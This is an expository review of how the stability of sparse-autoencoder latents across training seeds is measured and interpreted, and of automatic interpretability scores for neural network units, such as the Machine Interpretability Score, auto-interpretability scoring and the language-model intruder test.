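Suppose a latent's best matches in four other runs score 0.91, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.70, it reappears in three of the four runs, so the estimate is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.65, the same latent reappears in all four, so the estimate is 1.

Most studies count two latents as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Chance almost never produces such a match. For a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 other random directions has a similarity of only about 0.14. But 0.7 is a lenient standard, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore checked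 whether matched latents also fire on the same tokens. The activation strengths of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03. A match at this threshold therefore usually identifies the same latent, even when its direction has shifted somewhat.

The choice between best match and one-to-one matching matters much less than the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both matching methods and got almost identical sets of matched latents.

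### What stability proves about clusters

Before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, statisticians were choosing the number of clusters by checking whether repeated clusterings agreed. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, illustrates this with four groups at the corners of a square. An algorithm that must return two clusters has to merge groups, and it will join the two upper groups or the two left ones depending on the sample. If it must return five, it has to split a group, and it may split a different one each time. Every sample gives the same answer only when the algorithm returns four clusters.

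*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this intuition relies on the symmetry of the square. The paper defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples, where distance can be the share of point pairs that one clustering puts together and the other separates. Its theorem covers algorithms that minimise an objective function, as k-means tries to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. If a single clustering minimises the objective for the whole population, and the algorithm gets close to that minimum when it has enough data, then instability falls to zero as the samples grow. This happens because each large sample leads to a clustering near the one optimum, so any two samples lead to clusterings near each other. The optimum does not have to match the true groups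 for the theorem to hold.

K-means can give a stable result with the wrong number of clusters. Suppose three tight groups of equal size sit at positions 0, 3 and 10 on a line, and k-means is set to find two clusters. Merging the first two groups gives an average squared distance to the nearest centre of 1.5, while merging the last two gives about 8.2. No reasonable sample reverses a difference that large, so every run merges the groups at 0 and 3. If the middle group is moved to 5, the two options are equally good and the result changes from sample to sample. There are three groups in both cases, so the difference in stability comes from their spacing.

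Ben-David and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The points form no groups, yet k-means is stable for every *k* because the best solution is always to cut the interval into *k* equal pieces. A year later, Ben-David, Pál and Simon completed the analysis in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*. They proved that, for populations with finitely many distinct points, stability depends only on the number of optimal solutions.

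The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best possible solution. Ordinary k-means often stops at a solution that is better only than its immediate neighbours, and which one it reaches depends on where its centres start. Von Luxburg argues that this flaw makes stability more useful. If the groups are well separated and *k* is too large, different starting points split different groups, so the results are unstable. If *k* is right, the results tend to be stable, and if *k* is too small, they can be either. In one of von Luxburg's examples with three equal groups, ordinary k-means merged the same two almost every time, but its results became unstable when one group held 60% of the points. In the example with groups at 0, 3 and 10, ordinary k-means reaches the same wrong answer from any pair of starting points.

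*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) proposes a partial remedy. A good clustering should be stable, and none of its clusters should have a stable partition. This criterion would reject the merged cluster above, because that cluster splits reliably into the groups at 0 and 3.

It is unclear how much of this applies to SAEs. Von Luxburg limits the favourable conclusions to data with around ten clusters rather than a hundred, and SAEs have thousands of latents. The unfavourable conclusion is more general, because its logic applies to any method that minimises a cost. Agreement between seeds shows that training reliably reaches the same solution to the SAE's objective, which is to copy activations with few active latents. If that objective favours a distorted solution, every seed can produce the same distortion. For example, an SAE may have one latent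 for words beginning with "L" and another for "lion". It can use one fewer active latent on "lion" by leaving the general one off. The objective rewards this in every run, so the general latent could have the same gap across seeds.

### Why the measurements differ

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a latent as shared between two SAEs only if it had the same one-to-one partner when they compared encoder weights as when they compared decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

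Many of these "orphan" latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its firing well. Its similarity to its partner in the other run was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

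Song and colleagues are more optimistic, because they reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. For image models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, report an average similarity of about 0.5. The figures look contradictory, but they measure different things:

| Study | Model and number of latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Share of latents with a close match in both encoder and decoder | 30% |
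| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,000 | Average similarity (PW-MCC) | 0.80 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2, an image model | Average similarity | about 0.5 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 | Average reappearance probability | 0.75 |

An average similarity of 0.80 could arise because 80% of the latents match perfectly and the other 20% are at right angles to their counterparts, or because every latent has a similarity of 0.80, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the latents reappear. Real distributions lie between these extremes, though Paulo and Belrose found two fairly distinct groups, latents with close counterparts and latents with poor matches.

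Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when SAEs had more latents in total or more active at once, and more overlap after longer training. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia-160M as Paulo and Belrose did, and for each type of SAE they kept the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. Their 0.80 therefore shows the stability that careful tuning can achieve rather than the stability of a typical SAE.

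Studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable, and this is harder to explain. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which penalise the sum of the latents' strengths, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent. They attribute the older type's low score to its many rarely active latents, which match poorly between runs and lower the average.

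Stability results can differ widely even for the same model. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and found an average best match of 0.79. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on the same layer with twice as many latents, and their average was at most 0.32. The larger number of latents probably explains only part of the gap. Stability thus depends partly on how the SAE was trained, so researchers can't apply one study's figure to another SAE.

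In three of these studies (Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues), the runs with different seeds also used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match. A stricter test would change the data as well. Fel and colleagues altered 5% or 10% of the dataset and found instability similar to that from changing the seed.

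### The case for making consistency a priority

Song and colleagues argue that every SAE study should report consistency. If latents change with the seed, researchers cannot replicate each other's findings about them and have to explain the latents again for each new SAE. Consistency also matters when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the explanations, because outsiders can't check the examples. Many techniques, such as removing a latent to remove a bias from a model, already rely on consistency.

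They also respond to the view that SAEs only need to be useful. They think single runs are fine for exploration, but claims about safety or causes need units that do not depend on the seed. They answer the objection that researchers should study larger mechanisms instead of individual latents by arguing that a mechanism is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run.

They argue on theoretical grounds that sparsity can make the solution unique. Suppose an SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with exactly *k* active latents, and no two combinations of *k* latents produce the same activation. With sufficiently varied data, any two such SAEs must then have the same latents, apart from their order and scale. Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. They reconstruct imperfectly, and the number of examples the theorem requires is *k* times the square of the number of possible *k*-latent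 combinations. For 16 latents with 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits.

The experiments on artificial data are more informative. Song and colleagues generated activations from known features, trained TopK SAEs with several seeds, and compared each run's latents with the true features and with the latents from other runs.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs (PW-MCC) |
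|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the number of latents was right, consistency between runs was an excellent proxy for how well the SAEs recovered the true features. With twice as many latents as true features, the SAEs still found the features but agreed less with each other. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature well, and each run ends up with different ones. The comparison with the true features also counts only the 80 best pairs, whereas PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, includes the 80 surplus latents. An SAE can therefore have a low PW-MCC even when it has found every true feature, and nobody knows the right number of latents for a real language model.

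On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that more frequent latents were more consistent, with the average similarity of matched pairs rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. They also had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with the most similar directions scored 8.3 on average and those with the least similar scored 1.7, so similar directions generally have similar meanings.

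### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence that stability separates important latents from unimportant ones. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They called a latent in the anchor run stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other 95 runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. Most of the rest reappeared in many runs.

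Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero to find out what stable and unstable latents contribute. Stable latents fire more often (on 0.44% of tokens, against 0.18%) and more of them fire very strongly, so removing equal numbers would have made the comparison unfair. They instead removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Together, the four fire about 1.6 times as often as the single stable latent. They then measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token using the reconstruction. They repeated each test with ten random selections.

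Removing unstable latents changed both measures only slightly, but removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. Stable latents therefore carry most of the information that the SAE passes on and that GPT-2 uses for prediction. However, both measures are averages over many tokens, and a latent that matters greatly on one token in 100,000 would hardly affect them, so a small average effect is a poor reason to discard a latent that represents a rare but dangerous behaviour.

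Stable and unstable latents also differed in their descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and kept only the descriptions that predicted its firing reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions and 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new latents as stable or unstable.

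More training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also depended on the layer, falling from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10 in a further set of runs. An SAE trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable latents, which suggests that stability reflects something the model has learned.

### Real features that do not reappear

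Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents almost never reappear, but as a group they occupy a similar region of activation space in every run, so the unstable tenth isn't noise. This region is narrower than the one stable latents occupy. Unstable latents effectively filled about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of this region in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

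A small example shows how a region can be stable when its latents are not. Suppose run A has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1)$$

Run B has these three instead, which are also at right angles to each other:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

Every latent's best match in the other run scores 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 none counts as reappearing. But both sets of latents span the same space. If the activations in this space lie mostly along run A's axes, run A's latents describe them more sparsely, using one latent where run B uses three. If the activations have no preferred axes, neither set is better, and which one training finds depends on the random seed.

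To test whether this mechanism could produce the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane.

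Gerasimov and colleagues planted all 20 features themselves, so the features were real, and instability therefore can't prove that a region of activation space contains no real concepts. It does count against the individual latent, whose direction in this experiment was often an arbitrary mixture of several true features. A researcher who finds an unstable latent should be cautious about its name, but has reason to examine the group of latents around it. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that this mechanism is sufficient to produce the pattern, not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

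*PhysSAE* (2026) gives the same interpretation of results from networks that solve physics equations. Matched latents from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, which the paper attributes to different but equally valid ways of dividing up the same space. However, low similarity alone doesn't show that the divisions are equally valid, because meaningless directions would also match poorly.

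### Predicting stability from a single run

Training 96 SAEs is practical for GPT-2 but not for a large model. Lim and colleagues tested whether statistics from a single run can predict which latents will reappear in other runs. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs, and unstable if it had none in either. For each latent, they computed six statistics from its own run, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much less accurate the SAE's reconstruction is without it. They combined these statistics in a simple classifier to make the prediction.

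The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen stable latent higher than a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, which reached 0.816. Firing frequency alone reached only 0.610.

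Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. The plane experiment suggests that an SAE has more freedom to choose its directions in a crowded region. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, most consistently in the most crowded regions, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that crowded latents merely match a neighbour of their true counterpart. They tentatively suggest that the model has important concepts in crowded regions, which the SAE has to represent in every run.

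A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs. The labels are rough, since a latent that reappears half the time has a one in four chance of matching in both runs and counting as stable. The predictions improved slightly with five runs instead of three.

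The classifier makes it practical to estimate stability for millions of latents. But it predicts only whether a latent would reappear in another training run, so it has all the limitations of stability as a criterion, plus its own prediction errors.

### When stability is built in

If stability is desirable, one can design an extractor to produce it. Fel and colleagues did this with archetypal SAEs. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's direction can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations:

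$$D = WA$$

Here the rows of *A* are activations, and each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The directions therefore can't leave the region that the data occupy. A relaxed version lets them leave it slightly so that the SAE can reconstruct activations as well as ordinary SAEs do. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as classical methods, which are much more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

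Whether this stability counts as evidence depends on how it arises. Ben-David and colleagues note that an algorithm that always puts every point into one cluster is perfectly stable on any data. An SAE that always returned the same 16,384 directions, whatever the model, would also have a PW-MCC of 1. Reappearance is evidence only to the extent that real concepts reappear more often than artefacts do:

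$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{reappears})}{P(\text{artefact} \mid \text{reappears})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})} \times \frac{P(\text{reappears} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{reappears} \mid \text{artefact})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when an ordinary SAE is retrained, real concepts reappear 90% of the time and artefacts 10%. A reappearance then multiplies the odds that a concept is real by nine. If a constraint raises the two rates to 98% and 70%, the SAE becomes more stable, but a reappearance multiplies the odds by only 1.4 and so is much weaker evidence that the concept is real. Nobody has measured these rates for archetypal SAEs. Their constraint ties the directions to real activations, so it may remove artefacts rather than make them reappear more often.

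Simpler changes to training also raise stability, often at a cost. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on summed strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
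| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Someone who ranked these SAEs by stability alone would choose the type that reconstructs the activations least accurately.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights. Among latents still in use, the share that reappeared under a strict definition rose from under 2% to about 35%. Only roughly 1,700 of the 16,384 latents stayed in use, but this doesn't fully explain the higher share, because the number of reappearing latents also rose, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty might have learned similar latents. They also tested the surviving latents by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it wrote text. The text shifted towards the latent's described meaning in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty, counting only latents for which they could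 obtain a valid description.

Such a test provides evidence because the penalty does not guarantee its result. It also addresses a different claim, since two latents can point in similar directions and still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar directions and how many have the same effect on the output. Besides measuring stability, Fel and colleagues checked whether the latents of archetypal SAEs recovered the directions an image model uses for classification, and whether they could separate artificial mixtures of images. One could also train the same constrained SAE on activations whose coordinates have been shuffled independently of each other, and measure how much stability remains when there is no structure to find. Von Luxburg describes this kind of shuffling for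 clustering.

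## Scores computed by a second network

A latent can reappear in every run and still make no sense to anyone who reads its examples. Several groups of researchers therefore score a network's concepts with a second network, which may have learned some of what makes a concept clear to people. Image networks place photographs that look alike near each other, and language models can describe what a set of passages has in common.

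These scores need no raters when they are used, but like McDougall and colleagues' language-model grader, they are not internal criteria, because human judgment entered earlier, through the second network's training. How much entered varies by network. DINOv2 learned from photographs without labels or captions, while CLIP learned to match images with captions. DreamSim, a measure of image similarity, was tuned directly on people's judgments of which images look alike.

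### Comparing the images that activate a unit most

If the images that most strongly activate a unit resemble each other, a person can probably see what the unit responds to. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, turned this idea into an interpretability index. It takes the *M* = 5 images that most strongly activate a direction *u* and adds up their similarities:

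$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

Their main similarity measure was LPIPS, which passes two images through an older image classifier and compares the activations at several layers.

Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human choices using data from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. That study gave the two-alternative forced choice to at least 63 participants for each of nine image models, with 84 randomly selected units per model. For each question, Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS to pick the new image with the closest match among the nine reference images. In the early layers of one network, LPIPS predicted people's choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement was weaker in later layers. This modest result concerns answers to single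 questions, so it doesn't show directly that people find units with a higher index easier to understand.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the forced choice itself into a score. Each question has nine reference images that activate the unit strongly (*E*⁺), nine that activate it weakly (*E*⁻), and one new image of each kind (*q*⁺ and *q*⁻). Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average DreamSim similarity between a new image and a reference set. For each new image, the method computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

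$$\Delta_{+} = s(q^{+},E^{+}) - s(q^{+},E^{-}), \qquad \Delta_{-} = s(q^{-},E^{+}) - s(q^{-},E^{-})$$

The estimated probability of a correct answer is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-})}}$$

If the two differences are equal, *p* is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 questions. The constant α sets how quickly *p* rises, and Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it on 5% of the units that people had already rated.

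They then compared the score with human accuracy on 767 units, using three different similarity measures:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, by unit | Correlation with people, by model average |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Each unit's human accuracy is noisy because it comes from only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this noise limits the correlation to 0.82. DreamSim's correlation is therefore close to the highest these data allow. The table also shows that averages can be misleading, since LPIPS ranks whole models as well as DreamSim does but poorly predicts which units within them people will understand.

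Zimmermann and colleagues tested the score's predictions in a new experiment. They computed it for all the unrated units of two networks, selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each, and recruited 236 new participants. People were most accurate on the highest-scoring units and least accurate on the lowest-scoring ones, with random units in between. The correlation between score and accuracy across units was 0.85, although selecting units with extreme scores makes a high correlation easier to get. These results make it unlikely that the score matched the earlier data only by luck.

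The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which took roughly 1,000 hours on graphics processors. They estimated that the same study with human participants would cost over a billion dollars. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54). The earlier comparison of nine models had not shown this pattern.

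All this evidence concerns the extremes of activation, as in the original human task. A unit can score high because its strongest and weakest images are easy to tell apart, even if nobody could explain how it responds to the images in between.

### Similarity over the whole range of activation

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, include the images in between. They rescale a unit's activations so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1, and call the result for image *n* *ã*ₙ. They then average the similarity *s*ₙₘ of every pair of images in DINOv2's space, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the unit:

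$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The reported scores must be weighted averages, although the paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a latent that fires on 1% of images could score no more than 0.0001, but the reported scores reach 1.00.

On this monosemanticity score, SAEs look like a large improvement. The original neurons in the later layers of a CLIP model averaged 0.0135 and varied little, while latents from most of the SAEs averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. Zimmermann and colleagues found much smaller gains with their own score. On one layer of GoogLeNet, whose units already averaged 0.91, SAEs brought no clear benefit. On a less interpretable layer of another network, the average rose from 0.85 to at most 0.92.

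The networks differ, and so does the treatment of intermediate activations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show koalas. Any two koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have 0.01. A latent that fires equally on all the koalas and on nothing else scores 0.9. A neuron with a rescaled activation of 1 on the koalas and 0.5 on everything else scores only 0.0103, because about half a million unrelated pairs outweigh the 45 koala pairs in the average. Someone who saw only the top ten images for each would see the same koalas and find the two equally clear.

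The low score is defensible, since the neuron is active on everything and "koala" describes it badly. But the score barely distinguishes this neuron from one with no pattern. The gap in scores between SAE latents and original neurons therefore partly reflects how rarely latents fire.

The scale of the scores also depends on the second network. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a CLIP model, the original neurons' average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48, probably because CLIP assigns fairly high similarity even to unrelated photographs. Any pass mark has to be set separately for each network, since a score of 0.48 would be good with DINOv2 but no better than chance with CLIP.

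In the user study, people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and picked the set whose images seemed more alike and more clearly about one thing. The study had 71 participants and collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of units. The majority agreed with the score on 79% of all pairs, but on only 56% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1. For the pairs with the largest differences, agreement is reported as 93.5% in the main text and 100% in the appendix.

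The overall agreement figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because Pach and colleagues deliberately included many pairs with large differences in score. Two latents picked at random from one of the SAEs in the study would typically differ by about 0.2, a gap at which people agreed with the score only about two thirds to 70% of the time. People were also asked to judge similarity, which is what the score measures. They could easily name a latent for the colour yellow, which might fire on taxis, lemons and raincoats, even though its images have little else in common.

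*SemanticLens*, a toolkit for inspecting image networks, separates two reasons for low similarity. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each top image to the part that matters for a neuron and pass it through a network such as CLIP to get a vector *v*. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of examples:

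$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, they cluster the examples into two groups and add up the vectors in each:

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Bigl(\sum_{i \in \text{group 1}} v_i,\ \sum_{i \in \text{group 2}} v_i\Bigr)$$

If a neuron has ten examples of dogs and ten of cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each kind and 0.1 between them, its clarity is 0.48. A second neuron with 20 loosely related street scenes has the same clarity if every pair has a similarity of 0.48. But the first neuron has a polysemanticity of 0.89 and needs two names, while the second has a polysemanticity of only 0.10 and needs one vaguer name.

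In user studies with more than 218 participants, these measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments, and newer CLIP models generally did better than older ones. When the task was to pick the odd concept out of three, the measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues point out that crowd workers have a financial reason to hurry, so the participants' results may reflect their working conditions more than human ability.

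### Explaining a latent and predicting when it fires

For text, the usual method is auto-interpretability scoring. A researcher collects passages on which a latent fires and has a language model write a short explanation of what they share. A language model then uses the explanation, but not the original passages, to predict where the latent will fire in new text. The score measures how accurate the predictions are.

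The prediction can take three forms. In *simulation*, the model predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. Suppose the explanation is "mentions of watermelon", and in the text "a bowl of watermelon sorbet" the latent fires with strength 6 on "watermelon" and 8 on "sorbet". If the model predicts 10 for "watermelon" and 0 for the other words, the correlation is 0.46. In *detection*, the model predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage, so the same explanation would count as a success. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those are the ones that activate the latent.

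A poor score can have at least three causes: an unclear latent, a bad explanation of a clear one, or a model that misapplied a good explanation. Paulo and Belrose also object to the assumption that a latent is interpretable only if someone can put its meaning into a short phrase. They therefore dropped the explanation and gave language models the intruder test.

### Language models take the intruder test

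The 56 latents on which people averaged 65% came from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose gave the same test to five language models and, for comparison, computed three scores that were older or took less compute.

One of the three, example embedding scoring, was new and closely resembles the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses MiniLM to turn passages into vectors. The score depends on whether a new passage that activates the latent lies closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones, and whether a new non-activating passage lies closer to the non-activating ones.

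| Automatic score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Intruder test, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

With 56 latents, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's correlation is about 0.74 to 0.90, and the interval for example embedding is about 0.25 to 0.66. Claude's advantage over the embedding score is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the order of the lower scores is uncertain. The smallest language model averaged only 27% on the test, barely above chance, so the method needs a fairly capable model.

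Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding score did badly because MiniLM represents the passage as a whole. A latent may fire on a single token, and an ordinary embedding network can't interpret the highlighting around that token. The language models also had an advantage unrelated to their ability, since they did the same task as the people. Detection is a different task, so its score could measure something real about a latent and still correlate less with intruder accuracy.

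Claude comes close to replacing a human rater here. In the smaller comparison, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. But both raters were the paper's authors, so this compares Claude with SAE researchers rather than ordinary readers. Language models also tended to score latents lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose see this as a good sign that the models aren't relying on patterns people can't see. However, a pass mark chosen for people would reject too many latents when a model takes the test.

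In a variation on the test, all five passages activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths than the other four. When the four came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. Passages that activate a latent strongly therefore often look different from those that activate it weakly, and a score based only on the strongest activations covers only part of what the latent does.

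### How much the score depends on the procedure

Computing an auto-interpretability score involves many choices unrelated to the latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) changed four of them one at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording. Each experiment used about 250 latents from SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The paper tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*, which measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept in the explanation.

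The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. A value near 1 means the change hardly matters. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
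| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A latent's score may reasonably differ between encyclopedia articles and computer code, but it should stay about the same when the only change is a new random draw from the same collection. For most scores, however, a new draw almost completely changed which latents ranked highest. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten from another no more than chance would predict, or barely more.

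Low reliability also limits how well a score can agree with human ratings. By the square-root rule from test theory, a detection score with a reliability of 0.18 can't be expected to correlate above about 0.42 with those ratings, or with any other lasting property of a latent. If the errors are independent, averaging about 14 draws would raise the reliability on Pythia to 0.75, while Apertus would need about 40. The estimates for simulation and purity are so close to zero that averaging may not make those scores reliable.

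Paulo and Belrose's detection scores must have been more reliable than this, since they correlated with human accuracy at 0.50. Paulo and Belrose tested each latent on 100 prompts. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection, which left few examples for rare latents. Their figures may therefore be worse than those of studies with more text.

They also found that the four procedural choices together explained more of the variation than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% and the type of SAE for less than 7%. They conclude that differences between published SAEs may come from the procedure.

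This conclusion is sound for studies that used different procedures, but the percentages exaggerate the problem for a comparison within one study, because noise from the random draw largely cancels in an average over 250 latents. Changing the text collection does shift the average, and the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections. The result can also depend on which score is used, as two types of SAE were 0.44 standard deviations apart on simulation but only 0.01 apart on fuzzing.

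### Latents that miss what they seem to detect

Even a perfectly repeatable score can fail to reflect a serious fault. Suppose every passage that activates a latent contains a harmful request. A reader or language model shown only those passages will call the latent clear, even if it fires on only half of all harmful requests, because the passages don't include the requests it misses.

Detection scores also rarely reveal that a latent fails to activate on many examples of its concept, because the non-activating passages are usually random. If one passage in 1,000 contains a harmful request and the latent activates on half of those, a sample of 50 non-activating passages has only about a 2.5% chance of including a harmful request.

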